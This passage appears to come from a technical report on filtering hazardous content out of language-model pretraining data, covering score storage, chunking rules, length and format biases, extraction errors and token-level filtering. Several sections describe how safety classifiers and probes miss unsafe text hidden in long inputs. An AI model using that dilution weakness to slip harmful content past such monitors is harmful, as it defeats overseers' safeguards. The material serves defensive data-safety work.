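A developer who keeps every document's score can change the threshold with a database query. The *K2-Horizon* team selected training sets this way, by filtering stored labels for quality, topic, format and length. The study of web crawling also reused quality scores that another project had computed for every page of a crawl. Scores take up little space. For 9.7 billion documents, one 16-bit score each takes about 19 gigabytes, while an embedding of 1,024 16-bit numbers each would take about 20 terabytes (own arithmetic).

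Raw scores are worth keeping because buckets can be too coarse for a hazard filter. *K2-Horizon* sorted its scores into 20 fixed buckets, which works for quality tiers, but a hazard filter with a threshold near 0.01 could have nearly all of its difficult cases in the lowest bucket.

In a cascade, the encoder scores only the documents that the first stage sends on. Escalating documents with one listed term instead of two in *Deep Ignorance* would have required running the encoder on all the newly flagged documents. The stored scores are also sensitive, because a list of the highest-scoring documents would lead an attacker to the most dangerous text in the corpus. Hazard scores therefore probably should not be public, unlike labels for subject or quality, such as the three billion in the *propella-1* release.

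A new policy requires a new pass over the corpus. If a developer extends a filter for biological hazards to cover chemical weapons, the old scores don't identify the new material, because the classifier wasn't trained to detect it. The developer has to collect new labels, retrain the classifier and run it on the corpus again. A narrower policy, such as one that spares vaccine research, also requires this unless the old scores happen to rank those papers lower than the documents the developer still wants to remove.

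A developer can avoid this second reading by storing embeddings from a frozen encoder. Embeddings from a fully fine-tuned encoder are less useful because fine-tuning has adapted them to the old policy.

Stored subject labels can instead reduce the number of documents a classifier has to process. *Essential-Web v1.0* built a mathematics corpus by selecting all documents labelled as mathematics and running a specialised classifier on just those 116 million, about 0.5% of the collection (own arithmetic). A developer could likewise select the documents labelled as chemistry and run a new hazard classifier only on those. The subject labels would then be the first stage of a cascade, so a hazardous document labelled as history or fiction would never reach the classifier.

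## How document length distorts scores

A filter makes one decision per document, whether it's a photo caption or a 300-page thesis. Most classifiers can't process a thesis in one pass, and each workaround changes which long documents the filter removes. The same hazardous passage may score high on a short web page and low in a book. A harmless book may also be far more likely than a harmless page to trigger a false positive.

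### Input limits

Word lists and bag-of-words models can process text of any length, but neural networks have a maximum input length. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) note in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that many encoders still in use stop at 512 tokens. Their own encoder, ModernBERT, accepts 8,192, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned its larger version for *Deep Ignorance*. General language models often accept more. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three small judges with limits of about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, and *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) gives a limit of 128,000 for Llama models.

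| Model | Limit in tokens | Share of a 100,000-token thesis that fits (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and similar encoders | 512 | 0.5% |
| HarmFormer, as trained | 1,024 | 1% |
| ModernBERT | 8,192 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | About 32,000 | About a third |
| Llama models with extended input | About 128,000 | All of it |

A judge also needs room for its policy and its answer, so slightly less of the document fits than the table suggests.

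When a document is too long, the developer can cut it off at the model's limit, split it into chunks, or use a model with a higher limit. Cutting it off takes the least compute and works well when the opening contains what the label depends on. For example, a paper's abstract is usually enough to identify its subject. But a hazard label should depend on usable detail, which often comes later. If the thesis were cut off, ModernBERT would score it on only its first 8%.

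A higher limit doesn't guarantee that the model handles long text well. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 1.7 trillion of them in sequences of only 1,024, and in two-thirds of its layers each token can draw only on others within a 128-token window. *moBERTo* (2026) reports that the smaller ModernBERT's score for finding the right document in a Portuguese collection fell from 0.405 with 512 tokens of input to 0.287 with 8,192. A version trained further on Portuguese scored 0.583 and 0.617 at those lengths, even though this training used sequences of 1,024 tokens. The drop therefore had more to do with unfamiliar text than with length alone. A hazard classifier could have a similar weakness on unfamiliar subjects, so a developer should test it on long documents from the corpus itself.

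Long inputs also take more compute, because the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the length. Reading the thesis in one pass takes about 12 times as many comparisons as reading it in 8,192-token chunks, if every layer compares every pair of tokens (own arithmetic).

### One document in 40 chunks

Splitting a document lets the classifier read all of it, but the developer then has to turn many scores into one decision. Suppose an encoder with a 512-token limit reads a 20,480-token document in 40 chunks. One chunk, somewhere after the first, contains a hazardous passage and scores 0.95, and the other 39 each score 0.01. Every chunk of a harmless microbiology review of the same length scores 0.05.

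| Rule | Document with one hazardous chunk | Harmless review |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first chunk | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of all chunks | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average of the three highest | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.05 |

(All values own arithmetic.)

With averaging, the harmless review scores higher than the hazardous document, so no threshold can flag the hazardous document without also flagging the review. Using the highest chunk score avoids this. It is equivalent to flagging a document if any chunk scores above the threshold, the rule O'Brien and colleagues used.

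The drawback of this rule is that every chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless *n*-chunk documents it flags is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm is 0.5% for a one-chunk page and 18% for a 40-chunk document (own arithmetic).

Errors within a document are unlikely to be independent, because its chunks share a subject and a style. Suppose 90% of harmless documents never cause false alarms, and the other 10%, all from neighbouring sciences, cause them in 5% of their chunks. The average is still 0.5% per chunk, but the filter now flags only about 9% of harmless 40-chunk documents overall and 87% of those in the neighbouring sciences (own arithmetic). Shared errors therefore reduce the number of harmless documents flagged, but concentrate them in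 the fields that a hazard filter already damages most.

Top-*k* averaging, which averages only the *k* highest scores, is a compromise. With *k* = 3, a single false alarm at 0.95 gives the document a score of 0.32, while a hazardous passage that fills two chunks gives it 0.64. The developer could also require two chunks to exceed the threshold. If errors on different chunks are independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 18% to 1.7% (own arithmetic). But this rule misses a document with only one hazardous chunk, and top-*k* averaging may miss it too.

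No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish a correct score of 0.95 from a mistaken one. A language-model judge might be able to by reading only the highest-scoring chunk and some of the surrounding text, which would take far less compute than reading the whole document.

### Chunk size and overlap

A chunk can be shorter than the classifier's maximum input. A 300-token passage makes up 59% of a 512-token chunk but less than 4% of an 8,192-token one (own arithmetic), so filling ModernBERT's whole input can hide the passage among harmless text. Shorter chunks reduce this dilution, but they give the classifier less context and create more chances for a false alarm in each document.

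Short chunks are also more likely to split a passage. If chunks don't overlap, a boundary falls inside a 300-token passage about 58% of the time with 512-token chunks and 4% of the time with 8,192-token chunks (own arithmetic). Each part may look harmless on its own. An overlap of 300 tokens ensures that any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one chunk. The classifier then reads about 2.4 times as many tokens with 512-token chunks, but only about 4% more with 8,192-token chunks (own arithmetic).

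Chunking also affects the training labels. If every chunk inherits its document's label, the acknowledgements and reference list of a hazardous paper become positive examples, and the classifier may learn to flag similar text in other documents. Using a judge to label each chunk separately avoids this but gives the judge less context.

### Thresholds that depend on length

A developer can compensate for the extra false alarms by raising the threshold for longer documents. If errors were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a 40-chunk document at 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.0125% per chunk (own arithmetic). Errors aren't independent, so it is safer to group a sample of harmless documents by length and choose a threshold for each group.

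One objection is that the filter would then remove a hazardous passage posted on its own page but keep the same passage in a thesis, although a language model could learn from both. But wrongly removing the thesis discards much more text. If a miss is 94 times as bad as losing one harmless chunk, the threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 94), or about 0.0105, for a one-chunk page and 40/(40 + 94), or about 0.30, for a 40-chunk document (own arithmetic). This assumes that the score is a true probability and that the harm of a miss doesn't depend on document length. Removing only the hazardous passage, as token-level filtering does, would largely avoid the conflict.

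A single threshold can work reasonably well if the developer chooses it using whole documents. Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective API on 500-character pieces of each page, took the highest score, and chose a threshold of 0.4 on a separate set of pages. On their labelled web pages, precision was 0.80, meaning four in five flagged pages were toxic, but recall was 0.51, so the rule missed about half of the toxic pages. Precision would probably be lower on the open web, where toxic pages are much rarer than in their sample.

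### Counts and densities in word lists

Word lists have no input limit, but length distorts their results too. A filter that flags any document with at least two listed terms will flag more long documents simply because they contain more words. If listed terms appear at random in harmless text and a document should contain *m* of them on average, the chance of finding at least two is

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*).

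By our calculation, if harmless text contained an average of one listed term per 5,000 tokens, the filter would flag 1.8% of harmless 1,000-token pages, 59% of harmless 10,000-token papers, and nearly every harmless book. In practice, the listed terms cluster in certain subjects, so the effect would be smaller in most fields and larger in biology.

The *Deep Ignorance* figures fit this pattern. The word list escalated 8.42% of the pretraining documents but about 17% of the tokens, judging by the encoder's FLOP count. Escalated documents averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with 1,200 for the whole corpus (own arithmetic). The estimate assumes that the encoder read each escalated token once and that its tokenizer splits text about as finely as the language model's.

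The annealing data gives nearly the same ratio. The list escalated 9.36% of these documents, and the FLOP figure implies that they held about 20% of the tokens (own arithmetic). If the documents the filter finally removed were also twice as long as average, it removed 4.96% of the annealing documents but about 10% of the tokens. The removed documents may have been longer still, because the any-chunk rule also makes long documents more likely to be flagged. Developers should therefore report removal rates in tokens as well as documents.

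Dividing the number of matches by the document's length gives a density, which doesn't rise just because a text is long. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used density for their list of hazardous named entities. But density, like an average of chunk scores, can be low for a long document that contains a short hazardous passage. Ten matches in a 500-word page give a density of 2%, while the same passage in a 50,000-word book gives 0.02% (own arithmetic). Density can also be very high for a short text, such as 33% for a three-word title with one match.

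A sliding window can reduce both problems. The program calculates the density of every 500-word stretch and keeps the highest value, so the passage in the book scores about as high as it would on its own page. For texts shorter than 500 words, the program can still divide by 500, which stops a single match in a title from counting as a third of the text. Long documents have more windows that could cause a false alarm, so the threshold may still need to depend on length.

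### How much accuracy safety classifiers lose

Chen, Wu and Hu found in *LongGuard* that chat-safety classifiers miss more unsafe text as inputs grow. To look for the cause, they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the model's decision. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the total attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 in the six models they examined. Recall averaged 47.8% on the full texts, rose to 70.2% when the models processed only the unsafe passage, and fell to 24.0% when they processed an equal amount of the harmless text instead. Shortening the input therefore helps only if it keeps the hazardous passage, which is a further argument against cutting documents off.

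The team also found the effect when they replaced the Wikipedia text around the unsafe passages with other kinds of harmless text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average recall fell by 41 percentage points in conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia articles.

Chunking recovered most of the loss. The researchers split texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size separately for each model and text length. They flagged a text if the model judged either the whole text or any chunk unsafe. At 32,768 words, the average F1 score rose from 0.40 to 0.79, while at 256 words it rose only from 0.83 to 0.85.

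Chunking helped less when a model already handled long text well. On one test of long replies, it lowered the PolyGuard model's F1 score from 0.78 to 0.76. Chunking could only add flags in this setup, so extra false alarms must have caused the drop. Such false alarms would reduce precision much more in a web corpus, where hazardous documents are rare.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests with even longer inputs. The team trained probes on Gemini's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by placing requests among code files.

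| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe, highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
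| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The results closely match the 40-chunk example. Averaging scores over all tokens missed nearly every long attack. Using the highest token scores caught them all but also flagged most harmless inputs. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so if errors were independent, a false-alarm rate below two per million tokens would be enough to flag that many of them (own arithmetic).

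The window rule did well on both measures because a single stray token can't raise the window's average much, while a short attack can fill the window. Ten tokens would be far too short for an encoder's chunks, however, because an encoder processes each chunk without the surrounding text. A short window works for a probe because the activations at each token already reflect the text before it.

Part of the loss could come from the thresholds, which the team chose using short inputs. The short and long attacks were also different requests, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Training on long inputs made the attention-weighted probe much better at finding long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. A better rule for combining scores achieved similar accuracy on long inputs without this extra cost. For a hazard filter, the combining rule is therefore worth testing before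 training a classifier on longer inputs.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that dilution also affects judges at ordinary document lengths. They numbered the sentences in texts of mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked the judges to list the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. Recall and precision both fell as they added harmless sentences around a fixed number of harmful ones. In 1,500-token texts, Llama 3 8B's recall was highest when the harmful sentences were in the first third and lowest when they were in the last.

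The judges often got the number of harmful sentences about right but picked the wrong ones. That might be enough for a filter that removes whole documents, since it only has to detect whether a document contains anything hazardous. But every text in the main tests contained harmful sentences, so the tests couldn't measure how often a judge would report harm where there was none. The texts were also less coherent than a real paper, because they were random collections of sentences from social media and online comments.

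### Too little text and scattered knowledge

Very short documents, by contrast, may lack the context needed to judge them. A figure caption or forum reply may name a pathogen without showing whether the discussion is about treating a disease or causing one. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that the meaning of instructions aimed at AI agents can also depend on the surrounding text.

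Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed Llama 3 8B the sentences in a toxicity dataset one at a time. It labelled 37% of them toxic, although only 11% were. It caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but its precision was 28%. Showing it several sentences at once improved precision in some of the shorter texts, perhaps because the model could compare the sentences. A developer may therefore get better results by scoring a forum reply together with the question it answers, or a caption with its article.

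Short documents make up a large part of some training mixes. In the *Deep Ignorance* annealing data, instruction examples from the Flan collection make up 32% of the documents and average about 290 tokens. The academic documents average about 370 tokens (own arithmetic), which suggests many are abstracts rather than full papers. A classifier's accuracy on full papers may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on this data.

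Long documents can also spread hazardous knowledge over many chunks, none of which is alarming on its own. A technical monograph might explain a principle in one chapter, describe materials in another and report results in a third. If each of its 40 chunks scores 0.3, the average and the highest score are both 0.3, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the document. A language model can still learn from text that is split up, because it can pick up something from each part. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their models on sequences of only 2,048 tokens.

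Calculating the probability that at least one chunk is hazardous can overstate the risk of a long document. If the chunks are treated as independent, 40 ordinary chunks at 0.01 give 33% (own arithmetic), and 40 chunks at 0.3 give almost 100%, though a harmless microbiology textbook might score 0.3 throughout. The chunks aren't independent, since the same borderline subject raises all their scores, so multiplying the probabilities counts the same evidence many times.

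Chunk scores don't contain enough information to distinguish the monograph from the textbook. A small second classifier could take the embeddings of all the chunks in order, if the developer had enough labelled long documents to train it. A judge with a longer input could read the whole text, though dilution would still reduce its accuracy. The developer could also have a model extract the technical details from each chunk, then ask a judge whether they would be hazardous together. This would take too much compute for a whole corpus, but could be practical for the small number of long documents with many middling scores.

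## Document formats that classifiers misread

A hazard classifier learns whatever features separate the positive documents in its training set from the negative ones. If nearly all the positives are journal articles and most of the negatives are ordinary web pages, those features include abstracts and reference lists as well as dangerous knowledge. The classifier then treats the format of a journal article as evidence of hazard.

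### How a format becomes a false cue

Suppose 90% of the documents labeled hazardous in a training set are journal articles, but only 30% of those labeled harmless are. A classifier that treats content and format as independent evidence will multiply the odds of hazard by 0.9/0.3 = 3 for an article and by 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, for anything else. A harmless review article that would score 0.3 on content alone then scores 0.56, and a hazardous lecture transcript that would score 0.8 on content alone scores 0.36 (own arithmetic). With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes the article and keeps the transcript.

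Format can be legitimate evidence that a document is hazardous, since papers probably contain weapons-relevant detail more often than forum posts. But the mix of formats in a training set mostly reflects how the developer collected the data.

A misleading cue can make a classifier look better than it is. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), a simple model based on word frequencies separated sensitive documents from ordinary ones almost perfectly on the raw files. Its performance fell substantially after the researchers deleted secrecy markings and repeated distribution notices, so it had been relying partly on that text. A developer could run the same check on a hazard classifier by removing journal headers, section titles and reference lists from the test papers and measuring how far recall drops.

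### Harmless papers flagged, other formats missed

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on their expert-labelled documents, nearly all of them scientific papers, may struggle with other kinds of text. Because the negatives included many harmless biology papers, the look of a paper was probably not a strong cue in their case. The larger risk is that the classifier had seen few examples of hazardous knowledge outside papers. The lecture, exam and article rewrites fill part of this gap, but the same knowledge can take other forms:

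- A real transcript uses everyday words and unfinished sentences, and has no reference list.
- A forum thread can spread one explanation over several replies, with jokes and side remarks in between.
- An exam may put the technical content in short answer options, or list the correct answers on another page.
- A patent describes specific things in broad legal language.
- A table contains names and numbers but hardly any sentences.
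- A slide deck consists of fragments, and the speaker or the pictures supply the rest.

These are expectations based on how classifiers work. No published study seems to have measured a hazard classifier's recall on each of these formats.

Most of the annealing documents that the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed were academic papers. The sampled ones included ordinary medical research, such as a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, which suggests that some were false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues find the large share of papers unsurprising, because papers dominated the classifier's training data and are a natural place to find the targeted knowledge. Measuring how much each reason contributed would require labels for each format.

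The filters also made mistakes on StackExchange, where the team judged most of the removed documents it looked at to be false alarms. One was a question about protecting compiled software from reverse engineering. Some listed terms presumably have a second meaning in computing, and the encoder's training did little to teach it what harmless programming questions look like. The team looked at only a few random documents from each source and did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

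### Rewriting the same content in another format

The cleanest test would be to rewrite hazardous documents in several formats and compare the classifier's scores. No one seems to have published such a test of a hazard classifier in 2025 or 2026, so the closest evidence comes from classifiers that rate educational quality.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web documents in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions of each document with three classifiers, on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 5.

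| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Increase (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The paper gives the figure for FineWeb-Edu as about 7% in one place and 6% in another. In a further test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

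Some of the increase may be justified, because rewriting also removes clutter and may make a document clearer. The rewriting model can also add or drop information despite its instructions. Still, the result makes it likely that format affects hazard scores too.

The bias seems to come partly from the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B. Three people rated each of 100 documents using the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

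The wording of the labelling prompt also matters. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, measured how highly different quality classifiers ranked benchmark questions hidden in a large web corpus. Classifiers that produced better training data generally ranked the questions higher. The report notes that the labelling prompt for one classifier asked about accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, and didn't specifically reward a question-and-answer format. A hazard prompt could likewise ask about usable detail "in any form", to make the judge less likely to favour scientific prose.

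### Damage before the classifier reads the text

A classifier reads plain text that another program has extracted from a web page or PDF. When extraction goes wrong, the text no longer resembles the documents the classifier was trained on. The table gives the likely effects on three scorers for English text, inferred from how each scorer works, not from tests on hazardous documents.

| Damage | Word list | fastText | Encoder |
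|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns read straight across | Finds single words but loses phrases that cross a line break | Loses word pairs at line breaks | Receives sentences that make no sense |
| Table cells merged or emptied | Loses terms that have run together | Loses words and gains meaningless pairs | Can't match values to their labels |
| Formulas broken up | Loses names that contain symbols or numbers | Treats the fragments as separate words | Loses quantities and relationships |
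| Menus mixed with content | Counts terms that appear only in links | Averages the menu in with the content | Has less room for the content |
| Errors in scanned text | Loses misspelt terms | Treats misspelt words as different words | Copes with a few errors but not with many |

Scrambled columns do less harm to simple scorers than to encoders. If each line of a column has eight words, reading across two columns leaves seven of every eight neighbouring word pairs intact (own arithmetic). Scanning errors do more harm to simple scorers than to encoders, because exact matching fails on a single wrong character. If each character has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a 10-character term has an 82% chance of containing no errors, and a 25-character phrase has a 60% chance (own arithmetic). Cleaning steps may not catch these errors. The pipeline in *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026), which prepares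 scientific text for pretraining, removes a document only if more than half of its characters are garbled.

Navigation menus mainly cause false alarms. A health website may list dozens of diseases in a sidebar on every page, including the page with its opening hours, so a word-list filter would escalate the whole site.

If the extractor deletes a hazardous table, the classifier can't find it, but the language model can't learn from it either. Hazardous text is more dangerous when it is too damaged for the classifier to recognize but intact enough for the language model to learn from.

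The choice of extractor affects both what a filter has to catch and how well it can catch it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same web pages, then applied the same cleaning, deduplication and quality filtering to each output. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one extractor. Deduplication could have kept different copies of the same page for different extractors, but this explains little of the difference, because a second round on the combined set removed only 7% to 8% of the tokens.

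The extractors differed most on structured content. jusText generally removed tables, resiliparse kept them but sometimes merged columns, and trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells. Li, Gardner and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on data that included pages with tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The model trained on text from resiliparse scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. Better extraction evidently lets a model learn more from tables, presumably including hazardous ones. A developer who changes the extractor should test the hazard filter again.

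### Sorting a corpus by format

A developer has to know each document's format before finding out which formats a filter misreads. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a tool that labels each web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorial or Q&A forum. The team refined the categories by having Llama 3.1 405B label sample pages and reviewing the results. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models could not reliably tell them apart.

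They then distilled the labels into two 140-million-parameter classifiers, one for topic and one for format. Each was trained first on a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, then on 80,000 better labels from the 405-billion-parameter model. The classifiers could then label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

Sorting documents by topic alone would not reveal which formats a classifier misreads. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between topic and format labels with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the labels are independent and 1 when one completely determines the other. The score was about 0.10. Clusters of document embeddings could not replace format labels, since they scored 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 changed these figures by no more than 0.03.

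The hazard filter's position in the pipeline also affects which formats it receives. Both quality filters that the team studied increased the share of academic writing, tutorials, knowledge articles and Q&A forums. A hazard filter tested on a raw crawl will therefore receive a different mix of formats if it runs after such a filter.

With format labels, a developer can report recall and false alarms for each format. The numbers below are invented to show why this matters.

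| Format (invented example) | Hazardous documents | Caught | Recall | Harmless documents | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 600 | 588 | 98% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| News and reference pages | 250 | 240 | 96% | 700,000 | 5,600 | 0.8% |
| Exams | 100 | 92 | 92% | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% |
| Transcripts | 50 | 30 | 60% | 250,000 | 250 | 0.1% |
| All formats | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

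The filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate overall, but it misses 40% of hazardous transcripts and discards a fifth of harmless journal articles. The overall rates also depend on the mix of formats in the corpus. If transcripts made up half of the hazardous documents and the other formats kept their relative proportions, the same filter's overall recall would be 78% (own arithmetic).

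Each format needs enough labelled examples to give reliable figures. With 50 hazardous transcripts, the standard error of the 60% recall is about 7 percentage points, and with 10 it would be about 15 (own arithmetic). Someone also has to check the transcripts the filter cleared for hazardous ones. WebOrganizer's categories describe web pages, so a corpus with many patents or slide decks may need extra categories.

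### Correcting for format

Rewritten training examples address the problem most directly, because they show the classifier the same knowledge in different forms. A developer can also run papers through the pipeline's own PDF extractor and train on the damaged versions, keeping the original labels. To test whether the classifier can handle formats it has not seen, the developer can leave all lectures out of training and measure recall on them, then repeat this for each format. A final test should use real documents, because lectures written by a language model are tidier than real transcripts.

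Balanced sampling makes the share of positives the same in every format, so format alone doesn't predict the label. In the *Deep Ignorance* training set, each harmless rewrite would need about 9.6 times its current weight to give the rewrites the same share of positives as the original labelled texts (own arithmetic). *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a related bias in quality classifiers, which had learned to favour documents of a certain length. Changing the mix of lengths among the positives did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers sampled negatives to match the positives' lengths. The same principle should apply to format, although format is harder to match than length.

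Separate thresholds for each format are easier to add to an existing filter. They make sense when scores aren't true probabilities in every format, so that a score of 0.3 means something different for a transcript than for a paper. Wettig and colleagues did something similar with the FineWeb-Edu quality filter by selecting the highest-scoring pages within each combination of topic and format. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, though they had chosen the mixture of topics and formats to suit two of those tests.

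Lowering the threshold for one format can discard many harmless documents for each additional hazardous one it catches. If a lower threshold for transcripts in the invented example raised recall from 60% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the filter would catch 15 more hazardous transcripts and discard 2,250 more harmless ones, or 150 for each additional catch (own arithmetic).

A judge is the best option for formats that are too rare to provide many training examples, since judging a small share of the corpus takes little compute. The developer should send these documents to the judge without screening them with a word list first, because the list may clear a hazardous transcript that contains few technical terms. The developer should also test the judge on real documents in each format, because Chen and colleagues' judge did well on synthetic documents but failed to help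 on real ones. If the judge passes, its labels can also help train the small classifier, which may eventually handle the format without the judge.

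## Labelling tokens instead of whole documents

A document classifier assigns one label to each document, even if it handles every length and format well. Suppose a 10,000-token town history includes a 200-token passage on how a wartime factory made a chemical weapon. The developer has to either discard the 9,800 harmless tokens or keep the 200 hazardous ones. Scoring the history in chunks would find the passage, but the developer would face the same choice if the filter still removed whole documents. The alternative is to label each token and withhold only the hazardous ones from training.

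In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured how often documents mix wanted and unwanted text, using medicine as the unwanted subject. About 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than 10% medical. The other 40% or so had a few medical tokens in text about something else (own arithmetic). Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering with it would remove as many non-medical tokens as medical ones, and would leave in the medical tokens in unflagged documents.

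Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as evidence that models learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They counted clinical information, physiology and virology as medical, but not epidemiology, psychology or health policy. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu. They chose it over ordinary FineWeb because, in early experiments, even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on FineWeb, which would have left little knowledge to remove.

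Labelling single tokens by hand would take far too long, so they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a neural network that rewrites another model's internal activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as references to health. The labelling had four steps:

1. The researchers took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, with about 16,000 features. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature.
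2. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the mean.
4. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

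Step 3 requires two features because a single one can be misleading. A general health feature, for example, may also respond to biochemistry. Step 4 extends the labels to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of single technical words. The researchers chose the cutoffs mostly by inspection, and the labels still contained errors.

### The token classifier

Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford distilled the labels into a smaller classifier. They drew 8.2 million training tokens from 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers. Half of the tokens were medical.

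A token classifier needs context from both sides of a token, since only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or to malicious software. The researchers compared several frozen models that provide this context, each with a linear classifier on top. A pair of language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, worked best.

| Frozen model | F1 on web pages |
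|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| Encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu, 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of opposite-direction models, 61 million each | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half of its training text from PubMed | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, listed as 113 million | 0.885 |
| Largest pair, listed as 224 million | 0.894 |

The 61-million-parameter pair beat ModernBERT-Large with less than a third of its parameters (own arithmetic), so a small model trained on suitable text can outperform a larger general one. Adding PubMed papers had a less clear benefit. It raised F1 slightly on a validation set made up mostly of papers, but not on web pages.

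If the largest pair also has two models of the listed size, it has a total of about 450 million parameters, slightly more than ModernBERT-Large. Running the pair over the training text would take about 8% as much compute as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on that text (own arithmetic). Labelling whole documents with a 450-million-parameter encoder would take about the same amount.

A higher F1 score also led to better filtering. The researchers set each classifier to flag exactly 20% of tokens and trained language models on the results. The more accurate classifiers removed more medical knowledge for the same loss of other knowledge.

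### Masking the loss or hiding the token

Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens out of the prediction loss that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ *m*ᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

where *m*ᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context, so the rest of the text stays coherent. But it can learn something about them this way. If the name of a drug is flagged and the next sentence about its inventor is not, the model can use the name to predict the sentence, and so learns to connect the two.

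Removal replaces each flagged token with a placeholder and masks the loss on it as well. The model never sees the flagged words, but it has to learn from text with gaps.

### What token filtering achieved

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering in 521-million-parameter models, using thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured how well the models predicted medical and biological papers, where a higher loss means worse predictions. At the same medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss, so they retained more biology for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

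To show how much medical knowledge was gone, the researchers converted loss into compute. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted medical loss against training compute. For each filtered model, they then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

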